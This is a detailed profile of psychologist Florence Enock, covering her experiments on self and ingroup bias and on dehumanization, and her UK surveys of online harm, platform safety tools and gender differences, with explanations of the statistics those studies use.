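# Florence Enock: from experimental psychology to surveys of online harm and AI

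## Career, institutions and collaborators

Florence Enock is a social psychologist based in Britain who studies how people treat one another online and how they use and regard artificial intelligence. Since January 2026 she has been a Senior Research Fellow in AI and Social Cognition at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that researches the social side of digital technology. (Social cognition is the way people perceive and judge each other.) She uses surveys and experiments, and the institute's profile *Dr Florence Enock* lists two current projects. One is a trial to test whether months of conversation with large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT that produce text in reply to prompts, change what people expect of other humans. The other is about social biases in the reporting of online hate and abuse.

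### From the laboratory to online safety

Enock trained in experimental psychology at Oxford, where she completed her doctorate in 2018. Her thesis, *Cognitive and neural foundations of perceptual biases*, deals with a bias found in simple matching tasks: people respond faster and more accurately to things they associate with themselves or a group they belong to (an ingroup) than to things they associate with other people or groups. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence, funded the doctorate through a studentship, according to the acknowledgements in *Overlap in processing advantages for minimal ingroups and the self* (2020), a journal article that grew out of the thesis. In those acknowledgements, Enock and her co-authors also thank the late psychologist Glyn Humphreys, who first supervised the project.

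After Oxford, she took a postdoctoral post at the University of York, where she studied the role of dehumanization (seeing or describing other people as less than fully human) in social attitudes and behaviour. On the university's website, a doctoral researcher who works on the same subject names Enock and Harriet Over, a York professor, as collaborators.

By March 2023 Enock was a Postdoctoral Research Associate in Online Safety at the Alan Turing Institute in London, where she later became a Senior Research Associate. This subject is probably closer to her earlier work than it looks, because much online abuse is hostility between social groups, which she had already spent years studying with reaction times and rating scales. Her methods changed more, from laboratory tasks to questionnaires that thousands of people fill in, and so did her audience, which now included ministers and regulators.

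### The Turing Institute and the Online Safety Act

The Turing, founded in 2015, is the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. Its funding comes from research councils, partner universities and other partnerships. In May 2018 it gained a research programme on AI and public policy, announced in the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII's Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018). The Public Policy Programme helped public bodies use data and AI to make policy and run services, and worked on the ethics of doing so. It dealt with more than 100 policy-making organisations, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Helen Margetts*.

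The Online Safety Team sat inside the programme. In a submission to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, the Alan Turing Institute (2022) said that some of the team's staff built and tested machine-learning tools that flag toxic content, some advised on policy, and the rest ran an Online Harms Observatory to map how common online harm is and how it affects people. Online harm here means harmful content or behaviour that people encounter on the internet, such as hate speech, cyberstalking or misinformation. Enock's surveys fit best under the observatory.

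The submission was part of the preparation for a new law. The Online Safety Bill would require social media companies and search engines to manage the risk of harm to their users, especially children, and would give Ofcom the power to demand information from them. It became the Online Safety Act in 2023, as the government noted in its *Data landscape review report 2024 to 2025* (2026).

A regulator with those powers needs to know how much harmful content people meet, which people meet it, and what they want done about it. Little of this information was public. In *Tracking experiences of online harms and attitudes towards online safety interventions*, Enock, Johansson and colleagues (2023) noted that platforms did not typically release figures on exposure, that researchers defined harm differently, and that almost nobody had asked the public which specific measures it favoured. In its submission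 to Ofcom, the Turing also reported very few studies of how to get users to "flag" more posts, meaning report them to the platform, and none that directly tested whether users would do so if platforms explained what happens to a report. Surveys and experiments cannot replace the platforms' own records, but researchers can run them without the platforms' permission, which made them useful while the Bill was going through Parliament.

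It is hard to establish how much the research influenced the law. The London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE, 2026) credits the Public Policy Programme with having "informed" the Act. But LSE wrote this as Margetts's new employer, in the announcement of her appointment, and the credit covers the whole programme rather than any one survey.

The institute began to drop its online safety work in 2025. It was already concentrating on fewer projects under a strategy called Turing 2.0 when Peter Kyle, then the UK science secretary, wrote to its chair in July. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*, Kyle said he wanted the institute's non-defence work reoriented to support a focus on defence and national security. In August The Guardian reported that the Turing was shutting projects on online safety,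 housing and health inequality. About 50 of its 440 employees had been notified that their jobs were at risk, according to a later article archived by News Sniffer, *Head of UK's beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns*. Jean Innes, the chief executive, resigned on 4 September.

At a staff meeting afterwards, the institute's leaders told employees that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy, according to unnamed sources in Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). Computer Weekly counted 78 projects as closed, spun out or completed, which overstates the cuts because it includes projects that had finished.

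The future of the parent programme was also in doubt. Both of its co-directors had left by early September, when a member of the House of Lords asked the government for its view of the programme's potential closure. Lord Vallance replied for the government that the institute was independent and was handling its consultations internally (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). He neither confirmed the closure nor ruled it out. Several of the programme's staff went to LSE. LSE's *AI policy experts join DSI* names two of them, including the Turing's director of AI governance. Enock went to Oxford, where her profile gives the date of the move but no reason for it.

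### Collaborators

Helen Margetts founded the Public Policy Programme and directed it from 2018 to 2025. She is a political scientist who works on digital technology and government, and she started out as a computer programmer. She directed the Oxford Internet Institute from 2011 to 2018, and in June 2026 LSE appointed her to direct its Data Science Institute. She remains Enock's most regular co-author on the surveys. She wrote the 2023 report with Enock and two others, and she is Enock's only co-author on *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026).

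Jonathan Bright led the Online Safety Team and a second Turing team on the use of AI in public services. MIT Technology Review's speaker biography *Jonathan Bright* gives his previous post as associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute. He has edited *Policy & Internet*, a journal whose founding editor was Margetts. Enock joined the Oxford institute in 2026, and both of her senior colleagues at the Turing had worked there. She also co-wrote surveys with Bright on how public sector workers and doctors use AI.

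Pica Johansson was a research associate on the team and co-wrote the 2023 report. She, Francesca Stevens, Tvesha Sippy, Miranda Cross and the sociologist Judy Wajcman co-wrote a 2026 article on gender and online harm with Enock, Bright and Margetts. Sippy was also the first author of a 2024 survey on deepfakes, with Enock second.

### Who paid for the work

The UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) and Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded the 2023 survey. EPSRC also provided most of the Public Policy Programme's funding.

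Since then the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has become Enock's main named funder. It supported the 2026 report together with an EPSRC award held at the Turing. The fieldwork for that report took place in December 2025, a month before her Oxford post began, so the project spans both institutions. The AI Security Institute also funds her chatbot trial through a grant scheme called the Challenge Fund. The trial project runs from January to December 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*. The British Academy and the Leverhulme Trust separately fund her work on the reporting of abuse.

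The funders of the 2026 report had no part in its design, its analysis or the decision to publish, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026). Funders still influence a field by choosing which questions to pay for, and the change in funders from research councils to an AI safety body matches Enock's change in subject from social media to chatbots.

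### How to read the studies

In an **experiment**, researchers assign people at random to different conditions and compare the results. The groups should then be alike on average in everything except the condition, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce is good evidence that the condition caused it. A **survey** records people's answers to a set of questions. It can show that two things are correlated, but usually not why. For instance, Enock and colleagues found in 2023 that younger adults reported more online harm than older ones, and noted that this might partly reflect the longer hours younger adults spend online.

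Nearly all the survey findings are self-reported, so they depend on what respondents remember, notice and are willing to disclose. The 2023 survey asked about content that respondents themselves considered harmful, with answers such as "many times" and "occasionally", so two people could see the same posts and answer differently. Enock and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that a person's own sense of harm is still likely to indicate how the content affects them. Answers to policy questions are the public's opinions, not evidence of Enock's own.

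Enock's surveys draw respondents from two kinds of panel, and both kinds of sample are called "nationally representative". A polling company recruits a **probability panel** by selecting people at random from the population, for example by writing to randomly chosen addresses. An **opt-in panel** consists of volunteers who have signed up to take surveys, from which researchers draw a sample that matches the population on a few traits. The 2023 survey used a probability panel, Kantar's Public Voice, and 253 of its 4,012 respondents answered by telephone. The researchers then weighted the data, counting some people's answers more than others' to correct the balance. For example, the 318 respondents aged 75 or over counted as about 431.

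The 2026 report drew its 2,002 respondents from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and matched them to the UK population on age, gender and region, but not education. About 59% of the Prolific sample had a university degree, compared with 39% of the Kantar sample before weighting and 35% after. The surveys were three years apart and the Kantar one left out Northern Ireland, but neither difference could plausibly explain a gap of that size. Enock and Margetts warn that their respondents are probably more comfortable with digital technology than the average adult, and that the overall rates of chatbot use in their sample are unlikely to match those of the country as a whole.

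The last term is the **odds ratio**, which the survey papers use to compare groups. Odds are the share of a group that gives an answer divided by the share that does not. If 75% of one group say yes, their odds are 75/25, or 3. If 50% of another group say yes, their odds are 50/50, or 1. The odds ratio between the two groups is 3/1, or 3, even though 75% is only one and a half times 50%.

The papers sometimes describe odds ratios in a way that is easy to misread. Enock and Margetts write that regular chatbot users were "between 3.27 and 4.54 times more likely" than other people to trust what chatbots tell them, but those figures are odds ratios. If half of the other people trusted chatbots, odds ratios of 3.27 and 4.54 would mean that 77% and 82% of regular users did, which is a large difference but far less than three or four times the share.

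An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds. The papers also give a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how much chance in sampling could have moved the result. The interval doesn't account for an unrepresentative panel, such as one with too many graduates. Among regular users in the 2026 survey, men's odds of using chatbots for practical tasks were 1.48 times those of everyone else, with an interval from 0.99 to 2.23. Because the interval just includes 1, it is unclear from the survey whether there is any difference.

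## Experiments on how people see themselves and others

Enock's published experiments examine how much people favour themselves and their own groups, and what they think of everyone else. At Oxford she measured this favouritism in milliseconds, using a task that leaves little time for deliberate judgement. At York she asked people to rate the character and emotions of other groups, and used the answers to challenge an influential theory that prejudice involves seeing others as less human.

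### The matching task

Faces and names are poor material for measuring self-bias, because people have seen their own far more often than a stranger's. In 2012 the psychologist Jie Sui and her colleagues avoided this problem by using geometric shapes. A participant reads that, for example, the square stands for "you" and the circle for "stranger". A shape and a word then appear together for a tenth of a second. The participant has 1.1 seconds to press one key if the two match or another if they don't, and then learns whether the answer was right. This repeats several hundred times. The pairing of shapes and words varies from participant to participant, so if people are faster on average with "their" shape, the shape itself can't be the cause.

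Speed is one measure. The other is sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), which is needed because a participant who answered "yes" every time would get all the matching pairs right without telling anything apart. The formula is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of matching pairs that the participant accepts, F is the share of mismatched pairs that the participant wrongly accepts, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who accepts 84% of the matching pairs and 16% of the mismatched ones scores about 2. Someone who accepts half of each scores 0.

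### Favouring a team that means nothing

In *Overlap in processing advantages for minimal ingroups and the self*, Enock, Miles Hewstone, Patricia Lockwood and Sui used the task to test whether people favour a group with no history or purpose, which psychologists call a minimal group. They told participants that they had been assigned to Team Green or Team Blue by chance (in fact, assignment alternated by participant number) and told them nothing about their teammates.

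In the first experiment, 47 people did the task once with shapes for themselves and a stranger, and once with shapes for the two teams. When the shape and word matched, they took an average of 699 milliseconds to respond to their own shapes and 763 to the stranger's. For the teams, the averages were 698 for their own and 741 for the other. Average d′ across both tasks was 1.99 for "own" shapes and 1.40 for "other" shapes. Someone who accepted 76% of matching pairs and 24% of mismatched ones would score about 1.40. Participants were also more inclined to answer "yes" to their own shapes, which may explain some of the difference in speed, but d′ is designed to remove that tendency.

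The team advantage did not appear in every experiment. In the second, 22 people saw all four labels mixed together. They still favoured their own shape over the stranger's, but showed no detectable preference for their team. When another experiment with 22 people kept the personal and team labels in alternating blocks, the team advantage returned. The samples were small, and the second experiment could have missed a weak effect. But Enock had previously run the mixed version with college rowers, who still showed an advantage for their real team. People seem to prioritise a made-up team only when the self isn't competing for attention.

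Across 67 people from the first and third experiments, those who favoured their own shape more also tended to favour their team's shape more (r = 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.64). This correlation is the "overlap" in the paper's title. Enock and her co-authors suggest that it reflects self-anchoring, in which people project their view of themselves onto a group they know nothing about. The older explanation, self-stereotyping, is that people take on the group's qualities as their own. It fits less well here because the team had been invented minutes earlier and had no qualities to take on.

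The correlation fits self-anchoring but can't establish it, as the authors acknowledge. It accounts for about 22% of the variation between people, so much of the variation could have separate causes. The correlation could also arise because some people are better at prioritising anything that matters to a task. The authors think this unlikely, because earlier studies found no link between self-bias and a bias towards rewards, but they did not test it themselves. People who respond slowly may also tend to show larger gaps in milliseconds between any two conditions, which would inflate the correlation.

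Enock's thesis, *Cognitive and neural foundations of perceptual biases for the self*, is more cautious about a common mechanism. It has five main conclusions:

- The mind's representations of the self and the ingroup overlap, but partly distinct processes probably drive the two advantages.
- Ingroup bias holds up across different social contexts.
- Putting people into groups quickly changes what they perceive most easily, even when the groups are new and random.
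- There is no evidence that differences in how strongly people identify with a group, or in how they think of themselves, explain the biases.
- Self-bias and ingroup bias rest at least partly on distinct neural mechanisms.

The mixed-label experiment is a limit on the second conclusion, at least for groups that people have only just joined.

### Less human, or just less liked?

Reaction times can show that people favour their own group, but not what they think of outgroups, the groups they don't belong to. One influential view is that people see outgroup members as less human. In the "dual model", which the psychologist Nick Haslam proposed in 2006, people deny outgroups either the traits that separate humans from animals, such as civility and rationality, or those that separate humans from machines, such as warmth and openness.

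Harriet Over objected that nearly all of these traits are positive. A person who rates immigrants as less civilised may see them as less human or may only dislike them, and a test made up of positive traits gives the same result either way.

Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021), in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, therefore added insults. They first asked 30 people how far 60 traits applied to humans compared with other species, on a scale from −50 (only other species) to +50 (only humans). "Corrupt" averaged 39.0 and "cultured" 38.3, so people regard corruption as about as distinctively human as culture. With both kinds of trait in the test, the two explanations predict different ratings for an outgroup:

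| Explanation | Desirable human traits | Undesirable human traits |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanization | Lower than ingroup | Lower than ingroup |
| Dislike | Lower than ingroup | Higher than ingroup |

The researchers ran seven experiments with 130 people each. Participants rated how typical each trait was of their own group and of an outgroup: the other side in the Brexit debate, immigrants to the UK, or people with criminal convictions. The ratings broadly followed the second row of the table. In the first Brexit experiment, participants rated the two sides similarly across all twenty human traits, but rated the good traits as more typical of their own side and the bad ones as more typical of their opponents. Another experiment used the twenty traits that people thought best distinguished humans from angels, which were generally unflattering. The outgroup averaged 44.3 out of 100 on these,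 and the ingroup 18.4. The dual model makes no prediction about angels, but if having human traits makes a group seem human, these participants saw their opponents as more human than their own side.

In every experiment, participants also rated the groups on a picture scale that runs from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human, and they placed the outgroup lower than the ingroup. In one Brexit experiment, the averages were 70.0 for the outgroup and 90.7 for the ingroup. Enock and colleagues took this as confirmation that people do dehumanize the groups they had chosen, so the trait test should have detected it. But it also means that their results count more against the trait test as a measure of dehumanization than against the idea that people dehumanize outgroups, unless participants used the ape picture as just another insult.

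The other complication comes from the experiments on immigrants and criminals, which also included traits that people share with animals. In the combined data from 260 participants, the gap between ingroup and outgroup depended on how human the traits were, and it was probably wider for the uniquely human ones. The effect was small, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation an effect explains after setting the other effects aside) of 0.04, compared with 0.325 for desirability. The researchers didn't count this as support for the dual model, because the outgroup scored lower on both kinds of trait. A defender of the model could reasonably count it as weak support.

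A rival theory, infrahumanization, is about emotions instead of traits. It holds that people think outgroups feel less of the emotions unique to humans, such as pride and guilt. Its supporters had an answer to Over's objection, because their tests already included unpleasant emotions such as guilt and remorse, and people attributed more of these to their own group too. Enock, Tipper and Over replied in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* (2021) that an emotion can be unpleasant to feel and still reflect well on the person who feels it. Most people, for example, think better of a wrongdoer who shows remorse.

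They ran thirteen experiments with 1,690 people. The first six used pleasant and unpleasant emotions and broadly reproduced the earlier findings. The next six covered the same outgroups, including Muslims, climate change deniers and people who broke social distancing rules, but compared prosocial emotions with antisocial ones. In these, participants attributed fewer prosocial and more antisocial emotions to the outgroup, whether or not the emotions were uniquely human. The last experiment found the same pattern with minimal groups, where no stereotypes existed beforehand. This is probably the most persuasive of the York studies, because the team first reproduced the effect it was disputing and then showed that the result depended on the choice of words.

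### Helping and animal slurs

*Reduced helping intentions are better explained by the attribution of antisocial emotions* (Enock and Over, 2022) tested the dehumanization theory's claim that people are less willing to help those they credit with fewer human emotions. Right-wing British Christians rated the emotions of either Christians or Muslims, then said how likely they were to donate to a food bank for that group. The results appeared to support the theory for emotions such as compassion and remorse. When the researchers added uniquely human but antisocial emotions (contempt, envy and resentment), the relationship reversed. The more of these emotions participants attributed to Muslims, the less willing they were to help them.

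Two further studies, with 130 people each, manipulated the emotions directly. Participants read emails asking for a favour, such as one from a colleague called Alex who had missed out on a promotion and wanted a nomination. In the first study, willingness to help averaged 61.1 out of 100 when the sender expressed prosocial emotions and 33.5 when the emotions were antisocial. Whether the emotions were uniquely human made no significant difference (45.7 if they were, 48.8 if not). The emails were hypothetical, so agreeing to help required nothing of the participants.

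The paper closest to Enock's later work on online abuse is about animal slurs, which are common in propaganda and hate speech. In *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023), 208 people read voters' comments about two fictional political parties. The comments were unfavourable to both, but those about one party also called its members names such as rats, snakes and cockroaches. Participants then rated each party's character and said how far they would support harming it, for instance by signing a petition to dissolve it or restricting its funding. Support for harm averaged 58.2 out of 100 for the party with the slurs and 47.3 for the other. A second study, with another 208 people and emotions in place of traits, found averages of 50.6 and 42.0.

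The slurs made participants think worse of the party but did not significantly lower its overall score on uniquely human traits. In the first study, the fall in ratings on desirable traits accounted for about 55% of the variation in how much the slurs raised support for harm, while the change in ratings on uniquely human traits accounted for almost none. The slurs also raised ratings on traits shared with animals, which is consistent with dehumanization, but that rise did not predict support for harm, and the second study found no similar rise for emotions.

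The researchers controlled who read which comments, so there is good evidence that slurs increase support for harm. The evidence that they do so through dislike is weaker, because it rests on a correlation between two sets of answers from the same people. The researchers also did not compare the slurs with other insults, so "rats" may be no more harmful than "traitors" or "criminals". Enock and Over name this as a question for future research.

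### The case for dehumanization

Dehumanization researchers have rejected the critique. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called Over's version of their theory an "unrecognizable straw man". Defenders of the theory also argue that traits such as jealousy and spite show how much people like a group, not how human they think it is.

Jeroen Vaes made the most direct reply to Enock in *Dehumanization after all* (2023), which reused her 60 traits. His two main criticisms of her method were that most earlier studies had already controlled for desirability, and that a short fixed list of "human" traits ignores people's disagreement about which traits are human. In his two experiments, each with 127 UK residents, every participant rated all the traits for how typical they were of UK nationals and of immigrants, how positive they were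 and how human they were. Vaes then calculated, for each participant, the correlation between how typical a trait was of a group and how human it was, after removing the influence of positivity.

For comparisons with animals, the average correlation was 0.08 for UK nationals and −0.03 for immigrants, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. For comparisons with robots, the difference was 0.28 standard deviations. Vaes notes that such tiny correlations are normal when each is calculated from single ratings, but a correlation of 0.08 still corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in the traits people considered typical.

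His participants also rated immigrants more positively than UK nationals. This is a problem for Enock's argument, because dislike can't explain why people associate less human traits with a group they prefer. Enock had recruited only right-wing Leave voters for her immigrant experiments, while Vaes did not select by politics. Stereotypes might explain the association. The effect was stronger for negative traits, and people in Enock's pretest had rated "arrogant" and "cynical" as highly human. If Vaes's participants thought of British people as arrogant and cynical, the correlation would rise even if nobody saw immigrants as less human.

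Both sides may be partly right. Dislike is by far the larger effect in Enock's data, and tests that use only flattering traits can't distinguish dislike from dehumanization. But Vaes seems to have found a small effect that dislike doesn't explain. Enock and Over had suggested in 2022 that future studies use more emotion words and treat humanness as a matter of degree, which is close to what Vaes did with traits.

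Phillips takes a third position in *‘They’re Not True Humans’*, arguing that people can think of their victims as human in one sense but deny that they are human in another because of beliefs about their moral character. This might explain how Enock's participants could attribute many human traits to their opponents and still place them nearer the ape.

### The chatbot trial and the study of abuse reports

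Enock's chatbot trial follows the same people over time to see how LLM use shapes their "perceptions, expectations and evaluations of others", in the words of the Oxford Internet Institute. Most of her earlier experiments took a few minutes. That is long enough to measure a reaction to an email or a slur, but too short to measure a gradual change in what someone expects from friends or colleagues.

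If a survey found that heavy chatbot users were less patient with other people, chatbots might have made them less patient, or impatient people might prefer chatbots. A randomised trial can distinguish between these explanations, but over months of follow-up, participants may drop out and those in a comparison group may use chatbots anyway.

Her other current project is again about group bias, this time in how people report online abuse. Platforms rely partly on users to report abusive posts, so favouritism could affect which posts moderators see. For example, if people are more willing to report abuse of their own group, fewer people would report abuse of a small minority. The institute's profile of Enock gives no results for either project.

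## Surveys of online harm and how people protect themselves

Enock and the Turing's Online Safety Team ran three surveys about online harm between November 2022 and June 2023. They first asked whether people had seen harmful content, then which safety tools people used, and finally which kinds of harm men and women encountered and feared.

### What people had seen and what they wanted done

For the March 2023 report, Enock and colleagues added three questions to the end of a longer survey about AI. Respondents first read that some people worry about social media exposing users to harmful content, such as hate speech, false information and bullying. They then said how often they had witnessed content they considered harmful, and how often they had received it directly, for instance in a private message or a post that named them. Of the 4,012 adults, 66% had witnessed harmful content and 29%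 had received it. Among people aged 18 to 34, 86% had witnessed it, compared with 27% of those aged 75 or over.

Some of the report's more detailed figures are less reliable. Black respondents were more likely than White respondents to have witnessed harmful content (76% against 65%), but the survey included only 90 Black respondents, so the 76% has a margin of error of about nine points. The report is also inconsistent about how many people had witnessed such content "many times". In one place it gives the figure as 23% of all respondents, and in another as 23% of the 66% who had witnessed any, which would be only 15% of all respondents.

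Respondents then ticked the actions they thought platforms and the government should take. For platforms, 79% chose banning or suspending users who create harmful content, 73% chose removing the content, 69% chose making it easier to report and 68% chose ending its paid promotion. For the government, 72% chose large fines for platforms that fail to deal with harmful content, and 66% chose legal proceedings. Fewer than 1% thought platforms should do nothing.

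Support for bans differed little by party, with 83% of Conservative voters and 81% of Labour voters in favour. It differed more by age: 69% of people aged 18 to 24 favoured bans, compared with 88% of those aged 65 to 74, although the younger group had seen far more harmful content.

These answers are good evidence that the public approves of action in principle. But respondents weren't told of any drawbacks, such as moderators removing legitimate posts by mistake, and each could take "harmful content" to mean whatever they most wanted removed. Enock and colleagues also noted that their definition of harm was potentially broader than the one in the Online Safety Bill, so the 72% support for fines can't be read as support for the Bill.

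### Seven safety tools

The Bill would also require large platforms to give users tools to protect themselves, but these are only useful if people know about them and use them. In January 2023 the team surveyed 1,067 UK adults about their awareness and use of such tools, drawing on a different panel run through the survey platform Qualtrics. Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024) reported in *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms* that 67% of this sample had witnessed harmful content and 31% had received it. Both figures are within two percentage points of the first survey's, so the choice of panel probably made little difference to these results.

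More than 80% of the sample had used at least one of seven tools. The table shows the results for each tool, and the figures in the last column were calculated from the paper's counts.

| Tool | Had heard of it | Had used it (of those who had heard of it) | Had used it (of everyone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfollowing a user | 91% | 87% | 79% |
| Blocking a user | 92% | 83% | 76% |
| Reporting content | 86% | 62% | 53% |
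| Limiting who can respond to posts | 64% | 72% | 46% |
| Personalising the feed | 54% | 81% | 44% |
| Hiding likes and replies | 44% | 69% | 31% |
| Switching off the personalised feed | 31% | 81% | 25% |

(The paper's text gives higher awareness for the last two tools, 53% and 40%, apparently because it counts people who were "not sure".)

Bright and colleagues distinguish tools that prevent harm, such as changing the feed, from tools that people use after encountering it, such as blocking. The preventive tools were much less well known, but most people who had heard of them had used them. Publicity might not bring everyone else up to the same level, since some people presumably heard of a tool because they went looking for it. The 80% also overstates how many people were protecting themselves, because, as the researchers acknowledge, people unfollow others and adjust their feeds for many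 reasons. Someone might unfollow an account because its posts are boring, for example.

More than 60% of people who had blocked or unfollowed someone were always satisfied with the outcome, compared with 18% of those who had reported content. Users can block someone themselves with immediate effect, whereas a report needs a decision from the platform. In their discussion, the researchers omit "always" and write that only 18% were satisfied, but some of the other 82% may have been satisfied most of the time.

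The survey also found that about 26% of respondents had had one of their own posts removed by a platform. Of these, 48% (roughly 130 people) appealed, and 30% of those who appealed were happy with the response.

The researchers found that about 60% of people who knew of the reporting tool had used it, whereas only 20% of users in a 2022 Ofcom survey had reported harmful content. They suggested the difference might mean that behaviour was changing quickly. A simpler explanation is that Ofcom asked how people responded when they encountered harm, while the Turing team asked whether people had ever reported anything.

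### Who uses the tools

Bright and colleagues tested five hypotheses about who would use safety tools. They tested each hypothesis separately for every tool, including only people who had heard of that tool. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of using a tool change with one characteristic when the others in the model stay the same.

The first hypothesis was that people who worried more about online harm would use the tools more. This held for four of the seven tools: reporting, blocking, hiding likes and replies, and switching off the personalised feed. The second hypothesis was that people who had encountered harm would use the tools more. This held for all except limiting responses and switching off the personalised feed. People who had directly received harmful content had about twice the odds of having blocked someone and 2.4 times the odds of having reported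 something.

The third hypothesis concerned digital literacy, which made a difference only to unfollowing and blocking. But the literacy test included tasks as easy as sending an email, and everyone who took it was filling in an online survey, so the study may well have missed a larger effect. The fourth hypothesis was that women would use the tools more than men. Women were more likely to block, report and limit responses. They were also more likely to unfollow, but that difference did not hold once the researchers reduced the influence of unusual respondents. The last hypothesis, that left-wing users would use the tools more, failed. Right-wing respondents were more likely to report content and to hide likes and replies, and politics made no significant difference to the other five tools.

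The researchers call the second result "learning the hard way", meaning that people encounter harm first and protect themselves afterwards. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who has never seen harmful content has little reason to report any, so a link between seeing harm and reporting it is almost guaranteed. The preventive tools are a fairer test, and use of only two of the four was linked to seeing harm. Heavy users of social media also have more chances both to encounter harm and to use the tools. The model adjusts for this only by separating people who spend more than an hour a day on social media from everyone else.

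### Men, women and fifteen kinds of harm

The first two surveys asked about harmful content in general, so they could not show whether men and women encountered different kinds. For the third, in June 2023, the team listed and defined 15 harms. *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men* (Stevens, Enock and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of 1,010 women and 965 men from the opt-in panel Prolific. It left out 17 other respondents, including those who identified as non-binary, because the group was too small to compare. A short report by Enock, Stevens and colleagues (2024) had come out a few weeks earlier. The journal *Computers in Human Behavior* published the final version in 2026, with Enock, Stevens and Sippy as its first three authors.

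Men and women had seen roughly similar amounts of harmful content in the past year. More women than men had seen misogyny, bullying and eating disorder content, while more men had seen hate speech, misinformation, impersonation, threats of physical violence and doxing (the publication of someone's private details). Men and women did not differ significantly in their exposure to the other seven harms. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Are women more exposed to online hate speech?* likewise reports little difference between men and women, and more exposure among the young.

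The wording of the question seems to matter more than gender here. In the third survey, more than 80% of both men and women said they had seen misinformation in the past year. In the first survey, only 66% said they had ever seen anything harmful, although "false information" was one of the examples. People may recall more when they read a specific definition, or they may not consider much of the misinformation they see harmful. Prolific's members may also spend more time online than most people.

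The differences were clearer when the researchers asked who had been the direct target. These are the eight harms with a significant gap:

| Harm | Women targeted at least once | Men targeted at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Misogyny | 13.0% | 5.0% |
| Cyberflashing (unwanted sexual images) | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Eating disorder content | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Cyberstalking | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Misinformation | 28.6% | 39.6% |
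| Trolling | 10.9% | 22.4% |
| Hate speech | 10.9% | 15.8% |
| Threats of physical violence | 3.5% | 6.0% |

The journal version's abstract also lists image-based abuse, such as sharing someone's intimate pictures without consent, among the harms that target women more often. In the 2024 analysis, the difference between 1.6% of women and 0.7% of men (about 16 women and 7 men) did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

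Women were more afraid than men of receiving each of the 15 harms, including those that men received more often. For example, 47% of women feared being trolled, compared with 29% of men, although men were twice as likely to have been trolled. Stevens and colleagues suggest that the harms women face may be more threatening, or that fear leads women to take precautions that reduce their exposure. They also acknowledge that women may simply be more willing than men to say they are afraid.

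Both women and men named the media as a source of these fears more often than personal experience. Among the women, 65% named the media and 30% named personal experience. Among the men, the figures were 60% and 29%.

Women also reported more "safety work", meaning things people do to avoid harm, from using safety tools to holding back opinions. They were more likely than men to have used all seven tools in this survey. The list of tools differed from the one in January and consisted mostly of privacy settings.

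### What "489% more likely" means

Stevens and colleagues wrote that women were "489% more likely" than men to fear receiving misogyny. The shares were 48.5% of women and 13.8% of men, and the 489% comes from their odds:

- Women: 48.5 / 51.5 = 0.94
- Men: 13.8 / 86.2 = 0.16
- Odds ratio: 0.94 / 0.16 = 5.9

An odds ratio of 5.9 means that women's odds of fearing misogyny were 490% higher, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. But their probability of fearing it was only about 250% higher, since 48.5% is 3.5 times 13.8%.

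That is still a very large difference. The wording misleads more when most people in both groups give the same answer. Women were reported to be "94% more likely" to have made an account private, but 88.9% of women and 80.5% of men had done so, which makes women about 10% more likely. Bright and colleagues also use an odds ratio when they describe women as "58% more likely" to block other users.

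The Turing's press release, written by Enock (2024), repeated the claim that women were 96% more likely than men to have felt sad or low because of something online. The Sunday Post reported that women were almost twice as likely to say an online experience had affected them negatively. But 56% of women and 39% of men had felt sad or low, so women were about 1.4 times as likely. The newspaper also reported that women were targeted by abusive content significantly more than men. This is true of misogyny and cyberflashing, but men were targeted more by trolling, hate speech and physical threats.

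The abstract of the journal version gives plain percentages and no "more likely" figures.

### Whether fear keeps people quiet

The third survey's best-known result is that 23% of women felt comfortable expressing political opinions online, compared with almost 40% of men. The gaps were similar for challenging content they disagreed with (22% and 40%) and expressing other opinions (50% and 64%). Most men did not feel comfortable expressing political opinions either, which headlines about women tend to omit.

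The survey can't establish that fear causes women's discomfort, although The Sunday Post attributed it to "fears they will be targeted with threats and harassment" and the Turing's press release also presented fear as the reason. Stevens and colleagues ran 84 regressions, one for each pairing of 12 fears with seven online activities, and controlled for gender, age and internet use. In 32 of them, people with the fear were significantly less comfortable with the activity. Chance alone would produce about four such results, so there is almost certainly some link between fear and discomfort. The link was most consistent for political opinions, which had a significant association with nine of the 12 fears. Fear of image-based abuse had no significant association with comfort in any of the seven activities.

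The size of the link is less certain. The preprint reports an average 25% reduction in comfort, but this is close to the average for only the 32 significant results. Across all 84 results, the odds of being comfortable were about 15% lower on average among people with the fear.

The regressions also don't show whether fear or holding back came first, because everyone answered only once. Fear might make people hold back, but people who rarely post might also find posting more frightening. A generally cautious person might both fear abuse and avoid arguments, without either causing the other. Controlling for age and gender doesn't rule out these possibilities.

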